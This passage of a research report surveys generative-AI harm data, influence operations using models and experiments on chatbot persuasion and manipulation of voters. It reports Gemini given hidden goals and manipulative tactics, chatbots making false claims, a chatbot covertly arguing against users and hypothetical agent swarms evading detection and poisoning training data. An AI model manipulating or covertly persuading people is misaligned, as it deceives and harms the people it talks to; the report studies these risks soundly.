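| Financial and business | 62 | Loss of money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Cyberattacks, and excluding people from decisions about their data (11 each) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
| Physical | 9 | Loss of life (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Pollution, and excessive energy use (1 each) |

The category name "psychological harm" can mislead, because two-thirds of its entries were for sexualisation, often of people who appeared in pornographic images made without their knowledge, and only five were for emotional distress. Damage to public trust was rarely reported, with six entries for trust in public information and four for trust in institutions.

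Malicious use was the most common failure, contributing to 198 incidents. Hallucination, in which a model presents invented claims as fact, contributed to 56. Hallucination was common in systems that produce text, while malicious use was the leading failure for images, audio and video.

Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. Harms to autonomy affected these outsiders in all but one case, and political and economic harms affected society at large in all but one. Only reputational harm tended to affect the people or companies using or building the system. Li and colleagues argue that this removes a normal check on a risky technology, because those who choose to use it get the benefits while others bear most of the harm.

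By contrast, Velázquez and colleagues had earlier found that most of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself, which is plausible because a deepfake usually has a target. But the earlier study used language models to classify its incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method. The databases are also poor records of harm that builds up slowly in users, such as isolation or weaker critical thinking. Li and colleagues accept that counting such harm might change the balance between harm to users and harm to others.

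### Why press reports cannot give true frequencies

The AI Incident Database collects news coverage and merges reports of the same event into one entry. Its editor, Daniel Atherton, told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. He also said that entries have risen partly because of greater media scrutiny.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count combines three quantities. If E is the amount of use, h is the number of harmful events per use and r is the share of those events that enter the database, the count N is

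N = E × h × r

According to Booth, reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. With reporting habits unchanged, a 50% rise in a year would mean that each use of AI had become 50% more likely to cause harm if use stayed the same, but 25% less likely if use doubled. If journalists paid more attention, AI may have been no more harmful than before. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend estimating use and harm separately, and giving no answer when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom.

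Entries also differ in how much harm they represent. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. The 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, presumably because some summarised warnings about whole products instead of single cases. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour during the affair of January 2026, several times the total number of incidents in the database.

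Fraud gives a rough idea of how much harm goes unreported, because surveys of the public can be compared with complaints to the authorities. *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Malek Ash, 2026) estimated that Americans lost $68 billion to scams in 2025. The US Federal Trade Commission's official figure was $15.9 billion (Apetrei, 2026, *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*). *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) described two surveys in which few victims had told the federal government or local police, and many thought that doing so would not help them get their money back. The two loss totals come from different methods and include scams that did not use AI, but they suggest that official records miss most of the loss. News reports probably miss more, and they rarely identify the tools used. Booth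 found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer.

The choice of database also matters. Allmendinger and colleagues identified 9,001 incidents since 2016, 2,872 from the two collections that Li and colleagues used and 6,129 from the OECD's automated monitor. They compared 1,901 of the incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents. Their filings had mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democracy or the distribution of power. Companies seldom lose money for making public debate worse, as they can when a product is faulty.

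### Severity in the MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates 13 types of harm on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. The types include physical and financial harm and three recent additions: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or their ability to form it) and child sexual exploitation. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, though the supporting article has not yet been published.

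The tracker held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gave a total of 1,600 in November. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the 1,498 it held on 10 June:

| Domain | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 |
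| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 |
| Misinformation | 196 |
| Privacy and security | 112 |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 |

These figures include older kinds of AI, such as the software in self-driving cars. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of the incidents, and that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

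Of the 1,498 incidents, 1,166 were rated 1 (negligible) for direct financial harm and ten were rated 5 (catastrophic). The top rating describes the damage from one incident and does not imply a catastrophe on the scale of an epidemic that kills millions.

Giudici and colleagues calculated how unevenly the incidents for each type of harm are spread across the five levels. Environmental harm had the highest score and malicious content the lowest. They suggest that a high score could help identify priorities, but warn that it does not by itself mean greater severity. For environmental harm, the high score seems to reflect low severity, as hardly any single incident does noticeable damage to the environment. The score was 0.461, and their formula would give 0.462 if every incident had the same rating. Their separate analysis of direct harm shows that this rating is at the bottom of the scale,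 whereas the ratings for malicious content are the most skewed towards the severe end.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative rates incidents one at a time, and warns that its scale does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. Simon Mylius, one of the tracker's developers, told Booth that disinformation, loss of privacy and the erosion of rights are less obvious in any single incident but add up to significant harm.

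### What the public notices

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), largely the same team that studied the 499 incidents, surveyed 960 people in the United States for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. Each person read one of 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, such as asking it for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. About half had to suggest what might go wrong. The others read what did go wrong, which in the recipe scenario was a recipe that contained nuts and carried no warning, and judged how likely something similar was in real life.

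People who came up with a failure themselves most often mentioned poor output (27.8% of answers) or hallucination (26.7%). They rarely mentioned malicious use, the most common failure in the 499 incidents, or problems with how developers collect and use data, which contributed to 86 of them. The survey may have encouraged this, because most scenarios put the participant in the role of the chatbot's user, and people may not readily imagine themselves as criminals. Participants who read about a failure tended to think it more likely if it came from how people use AI.

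When asked about the overall impact of generative AI, participants who saw dangers mentioned job losses (12.8%), environmental damage (11.6%) and loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4%). The 499 incidents include only one entry for job loss and two for environmental harm. But these harms build up gradually, so the small number of entries is not evidence that the public is wrong to worry about them.

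The participants were unusually familiar with generative AI. About 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey. Users were overwhelmingly positive about the technology's impact, while most of the few non-users were negative, so the wider public may be more worried than these results suggest.

When asked who should address the harms, 48.9% of participants named governments and regulators and 46.7% named AI companies. Only 11.6% named users, often because they wanted users to check a model's answers. Such checks could prevent some of the harm from hallucination, but they would not help the victim of a deepfake.

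## How generative models are used in disinformation campaigns

Influencing public opinion was one of the earliest misuses of generative models. *Researchers Develop Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse From Real World Data* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a Google study of 191 reported cases of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. The most common aim, in 27% of cases, was to sway public opinion, and the most common tactics were impersonating real people and inventing new ones. Fake personas are only one part of a disinformation campaign, and models help with some parts much more than others.

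| Step | What a model makes cheaper | What still limits the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a message | Summaries of local disputes, drafts of strategy | Knowing what the audience already resents |
| Producing content | Articles, comments, translations, images | Very little |
| Building false identities | Biographies, portraits, fluent prose in another language | A past that survives checking |
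| Distributing | Pitches to editors, versions for each platform | Access to outlets and to accounts that platforms have not removed |
| Gaining attention | Trying out many versions | Competition for people's time |
| Changing belief | Arguments fitted to a particular reader | Existing loyalties and distrust of strangers |
| Changing behaviour | Specific calls to act | Whether believers can act and want to |

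Only some of the people who read a disinformation campaign's articles change their minds, and fewer change their votes. If a site publishes 1,000 articles with 50 readers each, one reading in 100 changes a mind, and one changed mind in 20 changes a vote, the campaign changes 25 votes. Using a generative model to double the number of articles will double the votes changed only if the extra articles get as many readers as the original ones. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, made a similar point in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024). He thought AI helped operators with volume and translation but not with their main problem, distribution.

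Models can help with planning too. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. Many operators join an existing argument because it is easier than inventing a message. For example, Chinese users had ChatGPT write complaints about data centres in the voices of Americans. CyberScoop reported little sign that anyone outside their own network of accounts noticed. OpenAI needs data centres, so it is not a neutral judge of such a campaign, but it did not claim that foreign propaganda was behind the opposition to data centres.

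### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

The best evidence on how campaigns produce content comes from DCWeekly.org, a site that posed as an American news outlet. Journalists at the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian propaganda network. Until 20 September that year, its operators mostly copied articles from right-leaning outlets. After that, they generally had a language model rewrite the articles before publishing them.

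Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used the switch as a natural experiment. They compared 22,889 articles from before and after it, all published before the exposure could have changed the operators' behaviour. Output doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The range of material also widened. An operator who copies whole articles needs sources that already have the right slant, but one who uses a model can take a story from almost anywhere and change its tone and emphasis. In a survey experiment, the articles from after the switch were no less persuasive, and Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, reports that they seemed no less credible.

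The comparison for persuasiveness is fairly demanding, because professional journalists wrote most of the earlier articles. The finding on volume is less certain, because the operators may have hired staff or received more money at about the same time. The war in Gaza, which began 17 days after the switch, also gave every news site more to publish. A doubling is still plausible, because rewriting is such a mechanical task. Neither finding shows how many people read the site or changed their minds because of it.

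Companies can close the accounts of customers like these, but some operators no longer need an account. Euromaidan Press' *The Register* describes research on CopyCop, a Russian network that launched more than 200 websites in roughly the first nine months of 2025. It used its own copies of Llama 3, a model that Meta lets people download. Other operators spread their work across several companies' products, so each company sees only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a campaign, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators.

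### Fake journalists and a fake research centre

A new website has no readers or reputation, so some operators try to borrow both. In October 2026, OpenAI described two such campaigns, one Iranian and one Russian, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles, most of them about the war between the United States and Iran, and to draft pitches to editors. One invented writer, Ervin B. Hoskins, warned Americans about the consequences of the war in a column in a small Florida newspaper (Mina, 2026, *Iran's Borrowed Faces*). About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026 (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English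 and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

The reach of the hundred articles is much harder to establish than their number. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, but most followers of a page never see a given article. Hoskins also appeared on the American site Daily Kos, but in a section where anyone can post without review. The Middle East Monitor is a more impressive case, since it ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Darren Linvill of Clemson, one of the researchers who studied DCWeekly, told NPR that AI had given the Iranians prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought an operation like theirs would have struggled with this a few years earlier.

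The Russian operators targeted Latin America and used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, and recruited local people who apparently did not know who they were working for. These recruits seem to have written much of its published material. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings. According to Antoniuk, some of the resulting stories spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials issued denials.

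The operators' most successful trick was in Peru. They say they impersonated a regional education authority and got schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera. The operators could have started this without AI by sending a school a convincing letter.

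The operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports to superiors are poor evidence until somebody finds an independent trace, such as the article about the Peruvian school. OpenAI judges reach by such traces, using the Breakout Scale published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The scale runs from 1, for posts that stay in one community on one platform, to 6, for material that brings about a policy response or calls for violence. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that the October campaigns were rated 4 and 5, the first that OpenAI had considered high-impact. The 5 evidently belongs to the Russian campaign, which NPR described as the widest-reaching that OpenAI had found. It was the third set of ratings in five months:

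| Campaigns in 2026 | Main use of ChatGPT | Evidence of reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns on AI debates (June) | Material for fake accounts | Little attention outside their own networks | 1 and 2 |
| The supposed expert institute in Israel (August) | Posts promoting its website | Few views per post, but 10,000–20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Iranian fake journalists (October) | Polishing articles and pitches | Articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
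| Russian false fronts (October) | Reports to superiors | Official denials and a politician's response | 5 |

The campaign with the highest rating used ChatGPT the least for material meant for the public. Four cases from one company are too few to establish a rule, but they fit Nimmo's view that distribution is the hard part. OpenAI remarked that the October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The ratings are also an imperfect measure of influence, because one politician's remark can lift a campaign to a 5 even if fewer people heard about it than about a campaign rated 4, and a high rating is not evidence that anyone changed their mind.

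Small errors can expose a fake institution. The supposed institute in Israel listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. An article on its website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the word for a traffic light in Russian and several related languages instead of the German "Ampel". OpenAI concluded that someone had put a Slavic text through translation software. The operators had told ChatGPT to remove signs of Russian from their social media comments, but ChatGPT had not written the articles.

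### Open campaigning and deception

Most political persuasion is not covert, and using AI does not make it so. A party that signs an advertisement illustrated with a generated picture of a hospital queue is open about who is speaking. The picture may be no more deceptive than stock photography if nobody takes it for a record of a real queue. If the party invents a speech by its opponent, viewers still know who paid for the advertisement but may come away believing something false. The institute in Israel, by contrast, published real scholarship while hiding who was behind it. Naming the sponsor helps only with hidden sponsorship, and marking footage as artificial helps only with invented speeches.

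Much false political material is domestic and fairly open about its source. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 items that the British charity Full Fact checked between January 2025 and March 2026. The most common subject was politicians' words or views, which 58 items misrepresented, often by imitating the voice of Keir Starmer, then prime minister. Fabricated announcements showed him and other authorities introducing fines for eating the wrong food or limits on how many flights people could take. The researchers traced large amounts of such material to accounts that seemed to favour the Reform UK party. Other accounts were labelled as parody.

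Well-known people also spread false material. A retired American general shared an AI-altered image of the shooting of a protester, Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis, and that post alone got more than 9 million views. The researchers thought it likely that at least some of the partisan items came from teams working for the money that popular posts bring in, who may not care about politics at all.

### Rating the potential harm of a single claim

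Full Fact's staff and a researcher at the University of Westminster rated each of the 112 items for its potential to do harm. They asked three questions:

1. Would a person who believed the claim be substantially misled, or only wrong about a detail?
2. Did enough people believe it to produce the harm in question?
3. Could those people act on it, and did they have a motive to, now or after hearing similar claims repeatedly?

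To answer these questions, the raters examined 14 points, including the size of the audience and whether the claim fitted a wider false story. An item counted as potentially harmful only if it passed all three tests and earlier research had linked similar claims to similar harm. A fake image of a "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital met these conditions. Elon Musk shared it, and it got more than 1.7 million views. No such incident had happened, but the image fitted a familiar story about dangerous migrants, and earlier studies had linked rumours about threatening outsiders to mob violence.

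By this method, 46 of the 112 items had the potential to cause or contribute to specific harm, and the other 66 had little or none. Of those 66, 24 made claims that too few people believed, 19 were about subjects that did not matter, 17 were wrong only in a narrow sense, and six were believed by people who lacked the means or motive to act.

Audience size was a poor guide to an item's potential for harm. Of the 22 items with at least a million views, more than half had little or none. One widely viewed image showed a supercar surrounded by flames in Los Angeles, but there was little that people who believed it could do as a result. A false claim that a Conservative member of parliament was defecting to Reform UK got only about 2,000 views, yet it came up at Prime Minister's Questions. A fact-checker who prioritized items by views alone would miss cases like this.

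The ratings are judgments about what could happen and do not show that the Birmingham image led anyone to violence. "Contribute to" is also an easy standard to meet when many similar claims are circulating. Doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had warned that users of the method might reach inconsistent results, so the team reviewed its ratings centrally. Requiring a precedent guards against speculation, but it could also lead raters to overlook a kind of harm that nobody has studied yet.

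The study's 41% figure can't be taken as the share of AI-generated falsehoods in Britain that are potentially harmful, because Full Fact chooses claims that are popular or might hurt somebody. Its selection also leans towards Facebook and Instagram because it runs a checking programme with their owner, Meta. Full Fact was certain that AI was involved in only 33 cases and almost certain in 13 more. The ratings also don't measure how much AI added to the potential harm, which would require a comparison with the same lie told by a human impersonator or made with ordinary editing software. The researchers found that confirmed or suspected AI claims made up 24% of Full Fact's checks in the period, up from 8% a year earlier, but part of that rise could reflect what the charity chose to check.

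### Coordinated groups of AI agents

In all these campaigns, people made the plans and used a model for particular tasks. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that this arrangement could change. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep lasting identities and memories
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content
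- adapt as people and platforms react to them
- need little human supervision
- can work across several platforms

The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election, illustrates the limits of disinformation campaigns before generative models. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. People had to write the posts, keep the accounts going and work out what was succeeding, which took time and money.

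Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to relax these limits. One operator could run thousands of personas. The agents could map a social network to find receptive communities and write for each in its own slang. Because their posts would differ in wording and timing, they could get past software that looks for accounts behaving alike. They could test many variations and keep whatever worked. They could also run continuously, spending months becoming familiar members of a group before trying to influence it. To a reader, their posts might look like many independent people arriving at the same opinion.

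Agents could also write text meant to end up in the training data of language models. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has duplicated articles across hundreds of web addresses that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign that the network mainly targets the software that collects training text. If the tactic works, a chatbot could later repeat the claims to people who would never have visited the sites.

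The researchers say the damage to democracy would depend on how platforms rank posts and make money, and that some trends, such as a return to established news outlets, could reduce it. The individual abilities are plausible, since agents in late 2026 can already carry out long tasks with little supervision. But there is very little evidence on whether a swarm would reach and persuade more people than the Internet Research Agency did.

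Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported, based on leaked internal documents, that GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, seemed to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. But the company may have exaggerated its abilities in these documents, as the Russian operators did in their reports.

Better confirmation would start with records from a real operation in which accounts changed their approach in response to their audience without a person telling them to. Platforms would also need to show who saw the posts. If a swarm had overcome the old limit on reach, its audience would extend well beyond a small group of heavy users, and the operation would have spent less per genuine reader than earlier ones did. Researchers would also need to find a change in opinion or turnout among people who saw the posts, compared with similar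 people who did not. Platforms hold most of the exposure data and restrict researchers' access to it.

The lack of a confirmed swarm of AI agents is only weak evidence that none are operating, because a good one would be hard to detect. But if every failure to find a swarm were treated as a sign that it was well hidden, the claim that swarms are operating could never be disproved. A platform could test the claim by randomly sampling accounts in a heated political discussion, including accounts that raised no suspicion, and checking whether a real person runs each one. If repeated checks found almost no AI agents, that would be good evidence that large swarms are still rare.

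## How much generated content changes beliefs and votes

Records of a disinformation campaign can show what its operators published and sometimes how many people saw it, but rarely whether anyone changed their mind. Experiments can measure this because researchers choose who receives a persuasive message. Recent experiments have found that a short conversation with a chatbot can shift political opinions by several points, often more than a campaign advertisement. It is much less clear how many votes this could change, because researchers generally paid people to have these conversations, and few voters have similar ones in ordinary life.

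### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers first ask each participant for an opinion, such as how strongly they agree, from 0 to 100, that the state should own the railways. A computer then assigns people at random to two groups. The treatment group talks to a chatbot that has instructions to argue for state ownership, and the control group has a conversation about something unrelated. Everyone then gives their opinion again. If the average rises from 40 to 50 in the treatment group and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the estimated effect is

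(50 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 8 points

The control group matters because people also change their answers for other reasons, such as having had time to think. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, party and everything else, so the persuasive conversation is the only systematic difference between them.

An average effect of 8 points does not show how many people changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still opposes state ownership and may vote as before. A shift in opinion can change an election result only if it is large enough to change how someone votes, or whether they vote, and lasts until polling day. Spreading a falsehood is different from changing a vote, because a person can believe and repeat a false claim without voting differently, and a chatbot can win a vote using only true claims.

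### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, which *Science* later published. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, ranging from small free ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. They could leave after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, which took nine minutes. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to see what increased the effect:

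| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training | 3.50 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (free models only) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
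| Information about the participant, used to personalise the arguments | 0.43 |

Personalisation made the least difference, although many people fear that AI will tailor propaganda to each voter's weaknesses. The reward model is more worrying because it raised the effect of a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Propagandists such as the CopyCop network already use their own copies of Llama.

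GPT-4o changed people's opinions about 41% more by chatting with them than by showing them a 200-word message. Between 36% and 42% of the chats' effect remained a month later.

The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with professionals' ratings. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. They also estimated that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

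The false claims seem to have been a by-product rather than the reason for the success. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior member of the team, suggested in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model asked for enough facts eventually runs out of good ones. The experiments measured agreement with political opinions, so they do not show how many of the false claims people believed or repeated.

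Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that conversation or personalisation was much more persuasive than a single generic message. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused Hackenburg's instruction to rely on facts and found that it reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, so the best technique evidently depends on the model.

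Chen, Kalla and Le also directly compared how much chatbots and a campaign video raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for cheaper tuition at state colleges. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average and the video by 13.5. The video lasted no more than a minute, while a typical chat had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so some of the advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer. Chatbots may also be more persuasive than skilled humans in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against competitive debaters, including four world champions.

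### Voters in three countries

Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before real elections and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. The researchers told each chatbot to argue for one candidate, be respectful and stick to facts. They used 12 models across the elections, including GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek (Free Malaysia Today, *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). In the American experiment, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot over about six minutes.

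The effects on people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate varied widely, according to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*:

| Election | Participants | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 towards Kamala Harris, 1.51 towards Donald Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 |

The largest shift came in a smaller test, in which 500 people discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts (Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*). This suggests Americans are not unusually hard to persuade. They probably had firmer opinions of Trump and Harris than of a ballot measure they had thought little about.

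The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. About one in 25 participants in the United States switched their intended vote, as did roughly one in ten in Canada and Poland, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Lin's *Governing AI Persuasion* reports that in Canada, one in 11 switched to Mark Carney after talking to the chatbot that supported him, and one in 13 switched to Pierre Poilievre. Lin says these people switched their votes, but Rand pointed out that intentions are not the same as votes. Participants had just heard one side for several minutes, and they still had weeks of news, advertisements and arguments with relatives ahead of them.

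Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. For comparison, they estimate that political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. They also report that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite being instructed to be factual. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), which may have made them more careful than the targets of a covert campaign.

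### Getting people to act

A chatbot might also influence politics by getting people to act on opinions they already have. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk to a chatbot about one of eight causes, including nuclear disarmament and child poverty. They then invited each person to sign a real petition with their name and e-mail address. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

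The chatbots that changed the most opinions differed from those that won the most petition signatures. Filling a conversation with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the techniques. Opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had.

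A campaign could therefore gain from chatbots without converting any opponents, if the chatbots got lukewarm supporters to vote. But voting usually takes longer than the minute or two needed to sign a petition at the end of a paid survey, so the experiment does not show that the same conversation would get anyone to vote.

### How often a model manipulates and how often it succeeds

Persuasion can be harmless or even useful. Researchers at Google DeepMind distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons to weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning, for instance by exploiting fear or misrepresenting information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes DeepMind's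 capability threshold for harmful manipulation as exploratory.

The nine studies covered public policy, investment and health. Participants first gave an opinion from 0 to 100 and then had one of three experiences:

- The control group turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side.
- A second group talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over but instructions not to deceive them or invent information.
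- A third group talked to Gemini with the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. The researchers then asked for opinions again and offered participants a chance to act, such as by signing a petition, investing part of a bonus payment or giving up part of it for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told everyone so at the end.

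Akbulut and colleagues measured how often Gemini used manipulative tactics separately from its effect on people. To count the tactics, they had another AI model search the public policy conversations for eight of them, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. To measure the effect, they compared Gemini with the cards on how often people changed their beliefs or took the offered action.

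More frequent attempts at manipulation did not reliably bring more success. On public policy, both versions of Gemini did better than the cards at changing beliefs and winning petition signatures. The two versions did not differ significantly from each other, even though one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. Gemini was most effective on investment and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure.

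Some tactics may have backfired. People changed their beliefs less often when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, though, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

A developer that only counts manipulative phrases therefore cannot tell how much influence its model has. Measuring only how often the model persuades people does not isolate manipulation, because the figure includes people convinced by good reasons. The results also cannot be converted into the percentage-point effects found in the election experiments, because the control group read one-sided arguments too. They compare Gemini with a persuasive set of cards, which is a harder test than comparing it with no persuasion.

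### From the laboratory to the electorate

An experiment measures the effect on people who had the conversation. The effect on an election also depends on how many voters have such a conversation and how much of the effect survives until they vote. If e is the effect in percentage points, s is the share of voters reached and k is the fraction of the effect that lasts, the change in a candidate's share of the vote is

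e × s × k

Suppose a chatbot wins over four in every 100 people who talk to it, about the rate at which Lin's American participants switched their stated vote. If it reaches 2% of voters and half the effect lasts, the candidate gains 4 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.04 percentage points, or four votes in every 10,000. Changing one number at a time gives very different results:

| Case | Effect (points) | Voters reached | Effect that lasts | Change in vote share (points) |
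|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4 | 2% | 1/2 | 0.04 |
| Weaker persuasion | 1.5 | 2% | 1/2 | 0.015 |
| Stronger persuasion | 10 | 2% | 1/2 | 0.10 |
| Effect fades faster | 4 | 2% | 1/3 | 0.027 |
| Conversation just before voting | 4 | 2% | All | 0.08 |
| Hardly anyone reached | 4 | 0.1% | 1/2 | 0.002 |
| Half of all voters reached | 4 | 50% | 1/2 | 1.00 |

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, so the one that could vary most in practice matters most. The effects in Lin's experiments differ by a factor of about seven, and the persistence figures in the table differ by a factor of about three. Reach could vary by a factor of hundreds, from a campaign chatbot that almost nobody opens to an assistant that half the electorate uses.

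The formula leaves out opposing campaigns. If a rival's chatbot reaches as many people and is just as persuasive, the two effects cancel out. The formula also assumes that the people who talk to a campaign's chatbot are like the participants in the experiment, but a real campaign's chatbot might mostly attract people who already support the campaign.

Reaching voters also costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that chatbots cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people to talk to them, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is useful but limited, and the estimate comes from simulations with an older model. Chen, Kalla and Le's later results suggest that newer models would cost less per persuaded voter, if people are no harder to reach.

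### An eight-week test in everyday use

The best evidence on reach comes from a field experiment that ended about a month before the November 2026 US midterms. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the service normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. One version secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week but let them choose the topics.

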